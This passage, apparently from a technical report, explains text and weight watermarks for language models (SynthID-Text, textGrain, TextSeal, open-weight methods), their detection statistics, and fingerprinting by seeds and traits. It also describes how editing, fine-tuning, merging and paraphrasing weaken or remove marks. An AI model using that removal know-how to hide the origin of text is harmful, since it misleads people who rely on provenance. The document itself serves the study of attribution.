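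The proof establishes a link between a text and a watermarking key. If a customer uses the model to write something defamatory, the text carries a genuine mark, but identifying the customer takes other evidence. The key must also stay secret. If a developer shipped the signing key with a downloadable model, anyone who ran the model could sign text, and a valid signature would no longer identify one operator.

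### A watermark designed for counting

Tracing can also go further than people want. In *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, Han and Hashimoto (2026) describe accusations of surveillance after Anthropic deployed a text watermark. They note that users respond to such marks by paraphrasing their text, and that many purposes, such as estimating how much of a set of essays is AI-written, don't require judging any single text.

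Their watermark uses a secret key to colour every possible response red or green. The program returns any green response the model writes, but sometimes discards a red one and has the model try again. Marked texts are therefore green slightly more often than unmarked ones.

A privacy setting, ε, limits how much more likely the marked model is to produce a given text than the same model without the mark. Even for someone who holds the key, this ratio can never exceed e^ε for a single text, which is about 2.7 at ε = 1. If half of all possible responses are coloured green, as is usual in the experiments, a marked text at this ε is green about 73% of the time. Finding that a text is green therefore multiplies the odds that it is marked by only about 1.5, which is too little to count as proof.

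The small excess becomes measurable over many texts. If 57% of a large set of texts are green, the estimated share of marked texts is (0.57 − 0.50) / (0.73 − 0.50), or about 30%. In mixtures of 2,000 web-style texts at ε = 1, Han and Hashimoto's estimates averaged within half a percentage point of the true share, although individual estimates were commonly off by several points. In a harder test, with only 100 essays on one prompt and the weaker privacy setting of ε = 2, the typical error was about 11 points.

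The protection applies to one text at a time. If an investigator had 50 unedited texts and knew that they all came from the same source, the evidence would multiply, and at ε = 1 the combined ratio would typically reach about 250. In these experiments, the colour came from a hash of the exact opening tokens, so changing one word there would replace the colour with a random one. Editing would therefore lower the estimates.

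### Two valid marks on one picture

Watermark designers faced rival claims long before language models. In the 1990s, many hoped that artists could prove they owned a picture by revealing a mark they had hidden in it. *Resolving rightful ownerships with invisible watermarking techniques* (Craver, Memon and colleagues, 1998) showed that for some uses the watermarks of the time could not settle who owned a picture.

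*Advanced Techniques for Dispute Resolving and Authorship Proofs on Digital Works* (Adelsbach and Sadeghi, 2003) explains the deadlock. The real author keeps an unmarked original and publishes a marked copy. With many schemes, a dishonest rival can make a false original and a matching false mark, which the detector finds even in the author's private original. Each side can then show its mark in the other's claimed original, so a judge cannot tell who came first. *Can Invisible Watermarks Resolve Rightful Ownerships?*, the IBM report behind the 1998 paper, introduced this as the ambiguity attack.

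Craver and colleagues proposed watermarks that would be harder to counterfeit in this way, but other researchers broke one of the constructions by trial and error. Adelsbach and Sadeghi prefer a procedure in which each claimant registers the work with a trusted timestamping service before publishing it. If only one claimant's mark passes the test, that claimant wins. If both pass, the one with the older timestamp wins.

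However, if two cheats both claim a picture and the real author never hears of the dispute, one of the cheats wins. Adelsbach and Sadeghi propose first finding every possible author, but this would need a type of watermark of which they knew only one example, and that one had limited resistance to removal. Courts can look at other evidence. In *Guiding Case No.224* (2023), a dispute between an image company and a beekeeping company, China's Supreme People's Court held that a watermark or a declaration of rights alone cannot establish who owns the copyright, so the claimant has to supply further proof.

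The older-timestamp rule also assumes that the later work derives from the earlier one. In a footnote, Adelsbach and Sadeghi acknowledge that the later party might have created the work independently, but they leave out this case because no automatic procedure could handle it. The omission matters little for hand-drawn pictures, since two artists rarely draw the same one. With the crab, the procedure would name whichever of Ruth and Dan had registered it first.

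## Tests of the text watermarks now in use

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI now put secret-key watermarks into text. Google uses SynthID-Text in its Gemini models. Anthropic announced its own version of SynthID-Text for Claude in August 2026, and OpenAI announced a different method, textGrain, in October. Meta had published TextSeal, with its code, in May. Anthropic and OpenAI say their systems do not identify users, so a positive test can at most support the claim that a text came from a particular company's models.

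### How SynthID-Text chooses a word

Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in *Nature* in 2024. Like the Gumbel-max method, it changes only the source of the randomness used to choose between plausible words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to a board game whose players read their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves still look random, but someone who knows pi can check whether they came from its digits.

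Suppose a model has written "The weather today was cold and", and gives "grey" a probability of 0.5, "overcast" 0.3 and "windy" 0.2. The program first draws several candidates at random according to these probabilities, with repeats allowed, such as "grey", "overcast", "grey" and "windy". It then feeds the secret key and the last few words into a function that gives every word in the vocabulary a random-looking 0 or 1 for each round of a tournament.

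Suppose "grey" has a 0 in the first round and the other two words have a 1. "Overcast" beats one "grey" and "windy" beats the other. The second round uses new numbers, and if "windy" now has a 1 and "overcast" a 0, the program writes "windy". A coin toss settles any tie. Real systems work the same way with more rounds. Averaged over many keys, "windy" still comes up 20% of the time. Even with a single key, two customers who send the same prompt can get different words, because the program draws new candidates each time.

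To test a text, the detector recomputes the numbers for each word from the key and the few words before it. It needs neither the model nor the prompt. The numbers average about one half in unmarked text and more in marked text, because winning words tend to have 1s. The detector reports a mark if the score for the whole text passes a threshold.

Before publishing the method, Google DeepMind tested it on live Gemini traffic. According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind served some of the traffic with a watermarked model and compared how often people clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. There was no statistically significant difference between the ratings of the watermarked and unmarked models. In a separate controlled study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. This is good evidence that the watermark doesn't make answers worse, but ratings don't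 measure how often a detector would later find it in an email or a forum post.

### Why predictable text carries little of the mark

For a single round with two candidates, it is easy to work out how much evidence one word gives. If both candidates are the same word, the key has nothing to choose between, and the word's number is 1 half the time. If they differ, the winner has a 1 unless both have a 0, so its number is 1 three times out of four. The average number for a marked word is therefore

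1/2 + (1 − C)/4,

where C is the chance that the two candidates are the same word. It equals the sum of the squared probabilities of all the possible words.

For two equally likely words, C is 0.5 and the average is 0.625. If one word has a probability of 0.99, C is about 0.98 and the average is only 0.505. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts. It would then have a 50% chance of detecting a marked text of about 87 words if every choice were between two equally likely words. If one word had a probability of 0.99 at every choice, the text would need about 55,000 words for the same chance. Extra rounds would reduce both lengths, but a word that the model is certain to write gives no evidence in any number of rounds.

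C is also the chance that two separate runs would pick the same word at that point, so the words on which separate runs agree carry the least of the watermark.

Sander and colleagues, who built TextSeal on the Gumbel-max method, give a formula for a lower bound on the expected total score of a text marked with that method. Unmarked tokens score 1 on average, and each bit of entropy in a marked text raises the expected total by at least 0.45. An unmarked text of 200 tokens scores about 200, with a standard deviation of 14, and only 1% of such texts score above 234. The table applies the formula to marked texts of the same length.

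| Free choice per token | Free choice in the whole text | Expected rise in score, at least | Chance that two ordinary runs match, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 200 bits | 89 | 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ |
| 0.5 bits | 100 bits | 45 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| 0.1 bits | 20 bits | 9 | about 1 in a million |
| 0.02 bits | 4 bits | 2 | 1 in 16 |

A text with one bit per token would almost always pass the threshold. At 0.1 bits per token or less, most marked texts would fall below it. The last row is the most awkward case for an investigator, because many people may receive the same answer and the detector will usually find nothing in any of their copies.

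Anthropic's examples include "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", where the only right continuation is "Mathematica", and the answer to 2 + 2. Neither leaves any choice of words to mark. Code is often exact too, and most of the mark in a program may sit in its comments, where the wording is free. Short texts are a problem simply because they contain too few choices of any kind.

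### What Claude's mark covers

Anthropic marks text from supported Claude models worldwide because, it says, it does not yet have a durable way to limit marking to one region. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 supported models, several released before the European rules on marking took effect on 2 August 2026. The text is also marked when customers use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud services.

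Text from Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and three other older models may not reliably carry the watermark if a customer changes the temperature or either of two settings, top_p and top_k, that restrict the model to its likelier tokens. A missing mark therefore doesn't rule out these models. Some loss of signal is expected at a low temperature because the model becomes more predictable.

A detected mark also does not mean that Claude is the author. When Claude corrects the spelling of a human-written letter, nearly all the words remain the writer's own, and the corrections may be too few to carry a detectable mark. When Claude translates the same letter, it chooses every word, so the translation carries the mark although a person supplied all the ideas. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to clean up or translate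 their own drafts could end up with an AI signature on them. Anthropic says that a mark shows only that Claude may have generated or processed the content, and that someone may have changed it afterwards.

Neither of Anthropic's articles gives a detection rate or a false positive rate. An outsider who gets a positive result for Claude therefore has no published figures for calculating how strong that evidence is.

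### textGrain and its entropy budget

OpenAI has published figures for its own mark. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, from October 2026, calls text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations. The company chose a narrower launch than Anthropic. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex would mark eligible text only in the European Union, with a rollout over several weeks. Customers who build products on OpenAI's models can switch the mark on in any country, but it is off by default.

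Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, describe how the method works. At each step, the program uses the key and the preceding words to sort the vocabulary into groups and give each group a random-looking score. It favours groups with high scores, then draws a word from the chosen group according to the model's own probabilities. Averaged over possible keys, every word keeps its original probability. The detector recomputes the scores and adds them up.

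The entropy budget is the share of the randomness at each step that the watermark key may control. With a budget of zero, the program samples as usual and leaves no watermark. A larger budget makes the watermark stronger and the answers less varied.

The more of a model's free choice the watermark key takes over, the more often two customers get the same text. Suppose an answer has 20 bits of free choice, spread over about a million equally likely versions, and the key takes over a quarter of it. With about 15 bits left, the chance that two customers with the same prompt get the same answer rises from about one in a million to one in 33,000. The quarter is an illustration, but every method of this kind makes a similar trade-off. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez et al., 2026) shows that a watermark which preserves the model's probabilities cannot gain more evidence per token than the entropy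 it removes. A stronger watermark for the provider therefore means less variety among its customers' texts.

### How often textGrain's detector finds the mark

OpenAI set its detector to flag about 1% of unmarked passages by mistake. At that setting, according to Rijo, it found the mark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of those of 400 tokens. Rates for mathematics were "substantially lower", as expected from the calculation above, because a proof or a sum leaves less choice of words.

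Editing reduced detection much more than shortening did, to 17% after a quarter of the words changed. Each changed word removes its own evidence and spoils the evidence from the next few words, because the detector can no longer recompute their numbers from the original context. If the numbers depend on the previous three words, one changed word can affect four scores. An honest writer revising a draft could easily change a quarter of the words.

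Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee found a theoretical reason to expect textGrain to suffer more from editing than Gumbel-max does. Let n be the number of tokens, ε the share of them that still carry the mark after editing, and Δ the probability left over at each step after the model's favourite token. For long texts, and leaving out constant factors, their results say that detection needs

textGrain: ε · Δ well above 1/√n

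Gumbel-max: ε² · Δ well above 1/n.

For a 10,000-token text in which the most likely token has a probability of 90% (Δ = 0.1), these formulas imply that textGrain needs roughly 10% of the tokens to keep their mark, while Gumbel-max needs only about 3%. These are order-of-magnitude estimates for very long texts and don't predict the detection rate for a 200-token passage.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee trace this weakness to the limited number of score columns that textGrain uses at each step, not to the randomness it keeps in the answers. They constructed a toy watermark that removes the same amount of entropy and remains detectable in some conditions where textGrain does not. With a fixed number of columns, OpenAI's method of adding up the scores succeeds in the long run wherever any test of those scores could, although its error rate falls more slowly than the best possible. With many more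 columns and a generous budget, a different test would detect watermarks that the sum misses.

### Meta's comparison of the methods

Sander and colleagues at Meta compared the methods for *TextSeal2*, an October 2026 successor to TextSeal. They used Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open-weight model, to answer everyday questions that ask for simple explanations. They adjusted the methods so that the answers varied equally, and set each detector to flag 0.1% of unmarked texts, a tenth of OpenAI's target. The table shows how many of the marked 200-token answers each detector found.

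| Method | Ordinary generation | With speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| TextSeal | 81% | 71% |
| textGrain | 89% | 67% |
| textGrain, with its own recipe for speculative decoding | not applicable | 84% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens at a time and a large model checks them, which speeds up the service. When the large model rejects a draft, it supplies a replacement. In these experiments, replacements made up about a third of the text, and with most methods they either lost the watermark or carried it under a different key. OpenAI's recipe for textGrain kept more of the watermark but produced 5% fewer tokens per round.

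Meta's researchers designed the method that performed best, and they tested their competitors' methods in a set-up they chose. The differences between 89% and 91% are also within the margin of error. The drop for SynthID-Text is too large to be due to chance, but it was measured in Meta's set-up, and Google or Anthropic may handle rejected drafts differently.

The textGrain detection rate is higher than OpenAI's own, 89% against about 80%, even though Meta used a much stricter threshold. The two tests differ in model, subject and sampling settings, and possibly in the strength of the mark. A detection rate is therefore of little use for judging a text unless it comes from a test on similar text with similar settings.

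TextSeal scores lower in ordinary generation because it switches randomly between two keys. The detector can't identify which key produced a given token, so it has to average the scores from both, which reduces the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √2. TextSeal2 merges the two keys into one combined set of numbers and adds fresh randomness, so the detector can score every token without this loss.

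The original TextSeal also uses a second model to estimate how much choice there was at each token, and gives more weight to the tokens with more choice. It searches for marked stretches inside longer documents, because an essay with one pasted AI paragraph may look unmarked as a whole when the student's own words dilute the signal. In Sander and colleagues' tests, the search still found the marked part confidently after tenfold dilution, while methods that score the whole document failed. People in their tests also made 6,000 comparisons between marked and unmarked answers in five languages and noticed no difference in quality.

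### What a positive test is worth

Suppose an investigator tests an unedited psychology text of 200 tokens with OpenAI's detector, and the detector finds a mark. Using OpenAI's figures,

likelihood ratio = 80% / 1% = 80.

The result is 80 times more probable if the text carries OpenAI's watermark than if it does not. Suppose the text came from an account that posted dozens of long reviews in an hour, and before the test the investigator thought there was a 10% chance that an OpenAI model had written it with the watermark on. The result raises the odds from 1:9 to 80:9, a probability of about 90%.

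If the investigator had instead run every comment on a large website through the detector, and only one in a thousand carried the mark, then for every 100,000 comments the detector would flag 80 of the 100 marked ones and 999 of the others. Only about 7% of the flagged comments would carry the mark, and most of the people who posted them would have had nothing to do with OpenAI.

If the 17% rate for edited text applies at the same 1% target, the ratio drops to 17. A prior of 10% then rises to 65%, and a prior of one in a thousand rises to less than 2%. At Meta's stricter 0.1% setting, a detection rate of 89% gives a ratio of 890, which would raise a prior of one in a thousand to 47%.

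A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. OpenAI's detector misses the watermark in 20% of unedited 200-token passages and correctly finds none in 99% of unmarked ones. An investigator who thought it 50% likely that a passage came from ChatGPT would lower that to 17% after a negative result, but only to 46% if a quarter of the words had been changed. For text generated outside the EU, where OpenAI leaves the watermark off by default, a negative result is no evidence that the text came from another source.

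Each company's detector detects only that company's mark, so investigators who don't know which company to suspect may want to try several. False positives add up with every extra detector, as they do with extra account codes. Five independent detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate, would together flag about 5% of unmarked texts.

The ratio of 80 compares marked with unmarked text, not one customer with another. Suppose Ruth and Dan both live in the EU and use ChatGPT, and a long post about the hotel tests positive. The detector would find the mark about 80% of the time whichever of them generated the post, so the likelihood ratio between them is 80/80, or 1. Anthropic says nothing in its mark or its key could reveal a user, an organisation or a chat. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds a mark. Only a user-identifying watermark or an output log could help tell Ruth and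 Dan apart.

A general mark can distinguish between two people only if one person's text is marked and the other's is not. If Ruth lives in France and Dan in Canada, and both use ChatGPT in the ordinary way, OpenAI marks Ruth's text and not Dan's. A positive test would then favour Ruth as the source by as much as 80 to 1. This evidence depends on where they live, however, and it would disappear if Dan had used another company's app that has the watermark switched on.

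Running the detector again on the same text adds no evidence. It applies the same key to the same words and gets the same score, so a second test cannot clear a writer whose text the detector wrongly flagged. Likewise, if two people each hold a copy of the same text, testing both copies adds no more evidence than testing one.

### Repeated phrases

The false positive rates above assume that each token in an unmarked text gives the detector a fresh random number. Repeated phrases break this assumption because the same few preceding words always produce the same numbers. In *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that people repeat themselves too. They cite Mark Antony's refrain in *Julius Caesar* that "Brutus is an honourable man" and the repeated shouts of "All's well!" in *Moby-Dick*.

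For example, if a person writes a chant of ten tokens and repeats it twenty times, a detector that scores all 200 tokens adds up the same ten random scores twenty times. If those ten happen to be a little high, the total will be far too high. With the Gumbel-max score and the threshold of 234, the chance of a false positive would be about 27% instead of 1%.

The usual remedy is to count each repeated sequence once. Cai and colleagues prove that, for Gumbel-max, the best detection rules they could derive amount to discarding the repeats. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee note that OpenAI's software for textGrain also scores only the first appearance of each sequence of preceding words. Discarding repeats brings the false positive rate back under control, but it would leave only ten scores for the chant, too few for a useful test.

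Repetition is more frequent where the model has little choice, as in code and lists. Some generators also turn the watermark off when a sequence repeats, because reusing the same numbers would push the model towards the same word each time and could trap it in a loop. Code and lists therefore provide less evidence of a watermark, both because their words are predictable and because the detector has to discard some of them.

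A detection report would be much more useful if it stated how many tokens the detector scored after removing repeats. A 400-token program in which half the sequences repeat gives at most 200 tokens' worth of evidence, and probably less.

### Who can run the tests

Most people cannot test a text for any of these companies' marks. Anthropic offers its detector as a private preview to eligible organisations, such as regulators, law enforcement, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational bodies, and to selected businesses that have to check their own Claude output. OpenAI began accepting applications from researchers and expert organisations in October and decides on them case by case. Rijo reports that OpenAI gives "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives" as its reason for keeping the text detector off the public web. Its tools for checking images and audio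 remain public.

Scott Aaronson proposed the Gumbel-max method in 2022 and has since left OpenAI. He told Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, that he was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

OpenAI's caution is reasonable, because its own figures imply that someone who scans thousands of texts and treats every hit as proof would sometimes be wrong. But restricted access creates a problem in disputes. A university may qualify to use a detector, while the student it accuses may be unable to repeat the test or try it on comparable texts. The hotel in the crab case would have to find an eligible organisation willing to run the test.

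Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* announced in 2024 that developers could use the method in a widely used open library, both to mark their own models' text and to detect the marked text with a classifier. Outsiders can therefore study the method, but they still cannot test for Gemini's mark without Google's key.

Sander and colleagues propose a compromise in which the company publishes one of TextSeal2's two keys and keeps the other. Anyone could then run a weaker test with the published key, and the company could run the full test with both. The private key would also help the company spot text in which someone had tampered with the public part of the signal. The method extends to more keys, perhaps one for each organisation that needs to check texts. Adding keys doesn't weaken the full test, but it does weaken each single-key test. With four keys, each key's link to the model's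 choice of words is half as strong as the link for all four together.

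## Tests of watermarks built into open-weight models

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI watermark text with software that their customers cannot control. This software adds the watermark as it samples tokens from the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model chooses the sampling software, and ordinary sampling produces unmarked text. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) concludes that most existing methods therefore do not work for such models. Researchers have instead tried to put the watermark into the weights, so that the model's probabilities favour certain words whatever software samples from them.

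### Training a model to imitate a marked one

Much of this work starts from the red-green watermark that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. At each step, the program uses a secret key and the preceding text to split the vocabulary into a green list, often a quarter of all tokens, and a red list. It raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount, commonly about 2, which multiplies the odds of choosing a green token by e² ≈ 7.4. This would raise a 25% probability of choosing a green token to 71%. The detector counts green tokens and reports a watermark if they make up far more than a quarter of the text.

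Gu and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model can learn to write watermarked text through distillation, in which a student model is trained to imitate a teacher. The student learned either from text the watermarked teacher had written or by matching the teacher's altered probabilities at every token. It then produced watermarked text with ordinary software, and the original detector worked on that text. In Gloaguen and colleagues' version, the green list of favored tokens depended only on the previous token, so the student had just one list to learn for each token in the vocabulary.

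### Changing the weights directly

Other methods add a watermark without training the model. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) changes only the model's last layer, which gives each token its score. The method adds a small random number, positive or negative, to each token's score, and the list of these numbers is the key. The model is then slightly more likely to produce some tokens in every context. The detector adds up the numbers for the distinct tokens in a text.

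Suppose the numbers have a typical size (standard deviation) of 0.5 and a text contains 100 different tokens. In unmarked text the positive and negative numbers roughly cancel, so the total is usually within about 5 of zero. In marked text the total would average about 25 in the ideal case, where the model gives all tokens equal probability. In real text some tokens are much more likely than others, so the total is lower.

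GaussMark (2025) adds random noise to weights deeper inside the model, and its detector has to run the text through the model. WAPITI (2024) changes the parameters of models that have already been fine-tuned (trained further on new material).

A newer method, *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026), alters a model's last layer so that it favours one of several green lists, depending on the meaning of the preceding text. The detector compares how probable a text is under the marked model and under the original. The typical result for unmarked text depends on whether a person or another model wrote it, so no single false positive rate holds for all unmarked text. An investigator would have to measure the rate on text like the text in dispute. The developer must also keep the original weights private, so the method cannot mark a model that is already public.

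### What happens when people modify the model

People usually modify open-weight models. They quantize them, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a cheaper GPU, or prune them, setting the least important weights to zero. They also merge models by combining their weights, and fine-tune them for particular tasks.

Gloaguen and colleagues watermarked Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, with several methods. They then modified it and had each version write 100 texts of 200 tokens. They set the detectors to wrongly flag 5% of unmarked texts. The table shows the share of marked texts that the detectors found.

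| Change to the marked model | Distilled red-green mark | Christ and colleagues' mark | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Quantized to 4 bits | 98% | 99% | 97% |
| Half the weights pruned | 100% | not tested | 97% |
| Merged equally with the unmarked original | 50% | 93% | 68% |
| Fine-tuned on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 51% | 66% |
| Fine-tuned on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 24% | 48% |
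| Fine-tuned on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 23% | 29% |

Each figure comes from 100 texts, so differences of a few points mean little, but fine-tuning lowered detection by far more. For the distilled mark, the likelihood ratio of a positive test falls from 99/5, or about 20, to 22/5, or about 4. The modified models still wrote fluently, so an investigator would see no sign in the text that the test had become weak.

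Christ and colleagues' watermark sits in a component that popular models lack, and Gloaguen and colleagues judge that it would not be durable on those models, regardless of its test results.

Quantization can weaken a watermark. *MarkTune* (2025) reports on another method of marking weights, with the detector set to flag 1% of unmarked texts. Detection fell from 96.4% to 75.4% after quantization to 8 bits, to 83.8% after pruning a fifth of the weights, and to 58.4% after merging. Bakshi and colleagues found that quantization had almost no effect on the four methods they tried.

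Fine-tuning affects watermark detection most on the kind of text it trains the model to write. Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned watermarked versions of Llama-2-7B to follow instructions, as developers do to make a chatbot, and then tested them on continuations of news articles and on answers to instructions. The detectors identified the following shares of the models' output at a 1% false positive rate.

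| Method | News continuations | Answers to instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled red-green mark | 95% | 9% |
| GaussMark | 78% | 30% |
| Christ and colleagues' mark | 97% | 71% |
| OpenStamp | 100% | 70% |

A developer who tested only news articles would conclude that the distilled watermark had survived, but an investigator would usually fail to detect it in a chatbot's answer.

Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, found the same pattern in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Fine-tuning the model on German or mathematics reduced watermark detection in that subject from about 98% to between 15% and 25%. In other subjects, detection fell to between 28% and 40%. The larger drop in the fine-tuned subject is a problem for attribution, because people fine-tune a model for the work they want it to do, and the text that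 circulates is likely to come from that work.

Scharff and colleagues also studied merging as users practise it. Hugging Face hosts more than 40,000 merged models, and most people who merge a marked model don't have its unmarked original, so they combine versions that all descend from the marked release. At each distillation step, the researchers made a temporary merged model and trained the marked one so that the merged model would carry the mark too. With one common merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by as much as 51. When they merged a German version with a mathematics version, the result carried a more detectable mark than either. Without this training, detection of GaussMark fell from about 89% to about 34% in an equal merge with the unmarked original.

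More training on marked text also helps the mark survive fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on about nine billion marked tokens, compared with 40 million in Gu and colleagues' recipe. One was trained only on marked text from the start. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, detectors still found the mark in 91% of its general texts at a 1% false positive rate, against 48% for a model trained with the shorter recipe. With fine-tuning on web text, the figures were 57% and 47%. Nobody has shown that the gain carries over to large models, where training on marked text from the start would be expensive.

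### A proof that removal costs quality

These experiments concern people who are not trying to remove the mark. Christ and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, someone who is trying cannot remove it without ruining the model.

The proof treats the constants added to the tokens' scores as a list of n numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary. The developer adds random noise of typical size ε to each number, publishes the result and keeps the original list private. As a vector in n dimensions, the noise has a length of about ε√n. To remove the watermark, an attacker has to cancel much of this noise without knowing its values.

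A change made without that knowledge is nearly at right angles to the noise. If it has length L, typically only about L/√n of it runs in the direction that would cancel the mark. Cancelling noise of length ε√n therefore takes a change of length about εn, which is √n times the length of the noise, or about 224 times for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The theorem also allows for a lucky attacker, which reduces the factor to about 68, ignoring constants. Such a change moves the list far from the original, and the proof treats distance from the original as loss of quality.

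A further step extends the result from the weights to the text, assuming that the attacker alters only these constants and that the text has enough freedom in the choice of tokens and enough different tokens. With ε = 0.3, the guarantee becomes meaningful at about 125 different tokens, but most of the roughly 300-token texts in the experiments had fewer than 100 different tokens.

Christ and colleagues ran their experiments on OPT, an older family of open-weight models from Meta. They added extra noise to marked models and used another model to rate the writing out of 100. Unmarked text scored about 60. With ε = 1 and extra noise twice as large as the mark, the score fell to zero, but the detector still found the mark at least half the time.

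The proof assumes that the attacker's best guess at the original list is the marked list itself, with equal uncertainty in every direction. Someone who knows what good text looks like can guess better, because ordinary writing shows how often each word should appear. That may be why fine-tuning on web text cut detection of this mark to 24% in 500 steps while slightly improving the model's writing by the usual automatic measure. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes the attacker lacks such knowledge and covers only changes to the constants. But the theorem offers little protection against someone with a large collection of normal text.

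Bakshi and colleagues did find one removal method that reduced text quality. They replaced the marked last layer with a random one and trained it on 800 million tokens, but the text's perplexity was still 352, compared with 15 for the marked model. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to another language model, and a high value usually means garbled writing.

Someone who has another good model without a watermark doesn't need to remove one. Christ and colleagues acknowledge that no watermark works against someone able to train an unmarked model, and they cite an earlier proof that a strong enough attacker can remove any language-model watermark. Downloading an unmarked model is much easier than training one. If a developer watermarked its next release, a user could switch to a competitor's unmarked model or a saved copy of the developer's older version.

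### Marking only the answers in French

A watermark too weak to detect in one text may still identify a model if someone can query the model many times. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) consider watermarks in open weights not yet suitable for deployment, because they lower the quality of the text and do not survive even ordinary fine-tuning. They use one for the narrower task of finding out whether a company is running a developer's model in breach of its licence.

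Researchers distilled a red-green mark into a model's answers to French prompts and trained the model to behave as before on everything else. To check a suspicious service, the developer sends it 1,000 questions in French, joins the answers and counts the green tokens. Each answer has up to 200 tokens, so the combined text can have up to 200,000.

A large enough sample can reveal a weak watermark. Suppose fine-tuning has left only 27% of the tokens green, instead of the 25% expected in unmarked text. In one answer of 200 tokens, the green share has a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so a two-point excess could easily be chance. In 200,000 tokens, the standard deviation is about a tenth of a point, so the same excess is about 20 standard deviations.

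Gloaguen and colleagues tried the test on three models with one to eight billion parameters. They covered 25 common situations, including heavy pruning and fine-tuning, and five in which the operator tried to defeat the test, for example by fine-tuning on French conversations. The test succeeded every time and never flagged an unmarked model. Two older methods, which teach a model fixed replies to fixed questions, often failed after fine-tuning.

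None of this would help the hotel with a single post. The investigator has no service to query, and the post is probably too short, or in the wrong language, to carry a usable signal. Even a positive test does not prove ownership on its own, because a dishonest company could put its own mark into a model it had taken from someone else. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore expect a court to want further evidence, such as records of training data, computing logs or electricity bills.

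### Traits that nobody added

Ordinary training also gives models traits that can be used to tell them apart. A common use is checking whether a service that resells access to models is passing off a cheap one as an expensive one.

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DistDNA*, collected reference answers from 115 versions of language models. They then sent each model 20 prompts, took four answers to each, and looked for the reference answers closest in meaning. The closest match was the right model 81% of the time, and a trained classifier raised this to 90%.

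Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 changed the answers more, on average, than switching to another model in the same family, so Hu and colleagues collected references at several settings. Every model they tested was among the 115, so the accuracy figures don't measure how often the method would name one of them when the service was running a model outside that set.

Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained models on exactly the same data and could still tell from generated text which model had written it. Differences in size, training settings and even the random seed were enough to make the models' text distinguishable.

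An investigator who has a copy of the suspect model can get stronger evidence from its weights than from its answers. *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) compared the weights of 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models and classified every pair correctly, in under 30 seconds of computing. Because the test included only 90 unrelated pairs, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%.

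### The seed a model was trained from

Before training, a model's weights are random numbers generated from a seed. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that this seed leaves a trace that survives training. The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026.

The trace begins as a preference for certain tokens. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested untrained models on random sequences of tokens. One small model chose its most frequent token 58.5 times as often as an even choice from the whole vocabulary would predict. In a larger model, seeds 42 and 43 produced different most frequent tokens. The paper attributes the preference to the model's layers, which push the internal representations of different inputs towards one direction that depends on the initial random weights. Tokens that lie in that direction get higher scores whatever the input.

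Training hides most of this preference. Tong and colleagues measured how closely a trained model's ranking of these inputs still followed that of its untrained ancestor, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. The average was about 0.006, which is tiny but still above chance. Their test combines many such measurements from 10,000 random inputs so that small agreements add up.

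The experiments used small models trained from four seeds on about ten billion tokens of web text. Each trained model matched the untrained model it started from, with p-values below 0.01, meaning that unrelated models would agree so closely less than once in a hundred tries. Models from different seeds did not match, with p-values above 0.2. The test was also correct after further training on children's stories and on computer code, where four earlier methods made several mistakes. On a benchmark of 58 models, covering fine-tuning, merging and other changes, it was nearly perfect.

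The test compares the internal outputs of two models on the same inputs, so an investigator needs to run both. An investigator who has only an anonymous post can't do that.

The training seed is also different from the sampling seed that Ruth and Dan shared. The developer uses a training seed once, before the model has learned anything, and every downloaded copy inherits its effects. A user picks a sampling seed for each picture or answer. Goren and colleagues could use a secret sampling seed as proof of authorship because it belonged to a single run. If the developer trained a model from seed 42 and Ruth generated her crab with seed 42, the two numbers would be unrelated.

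### The same mark in every copy

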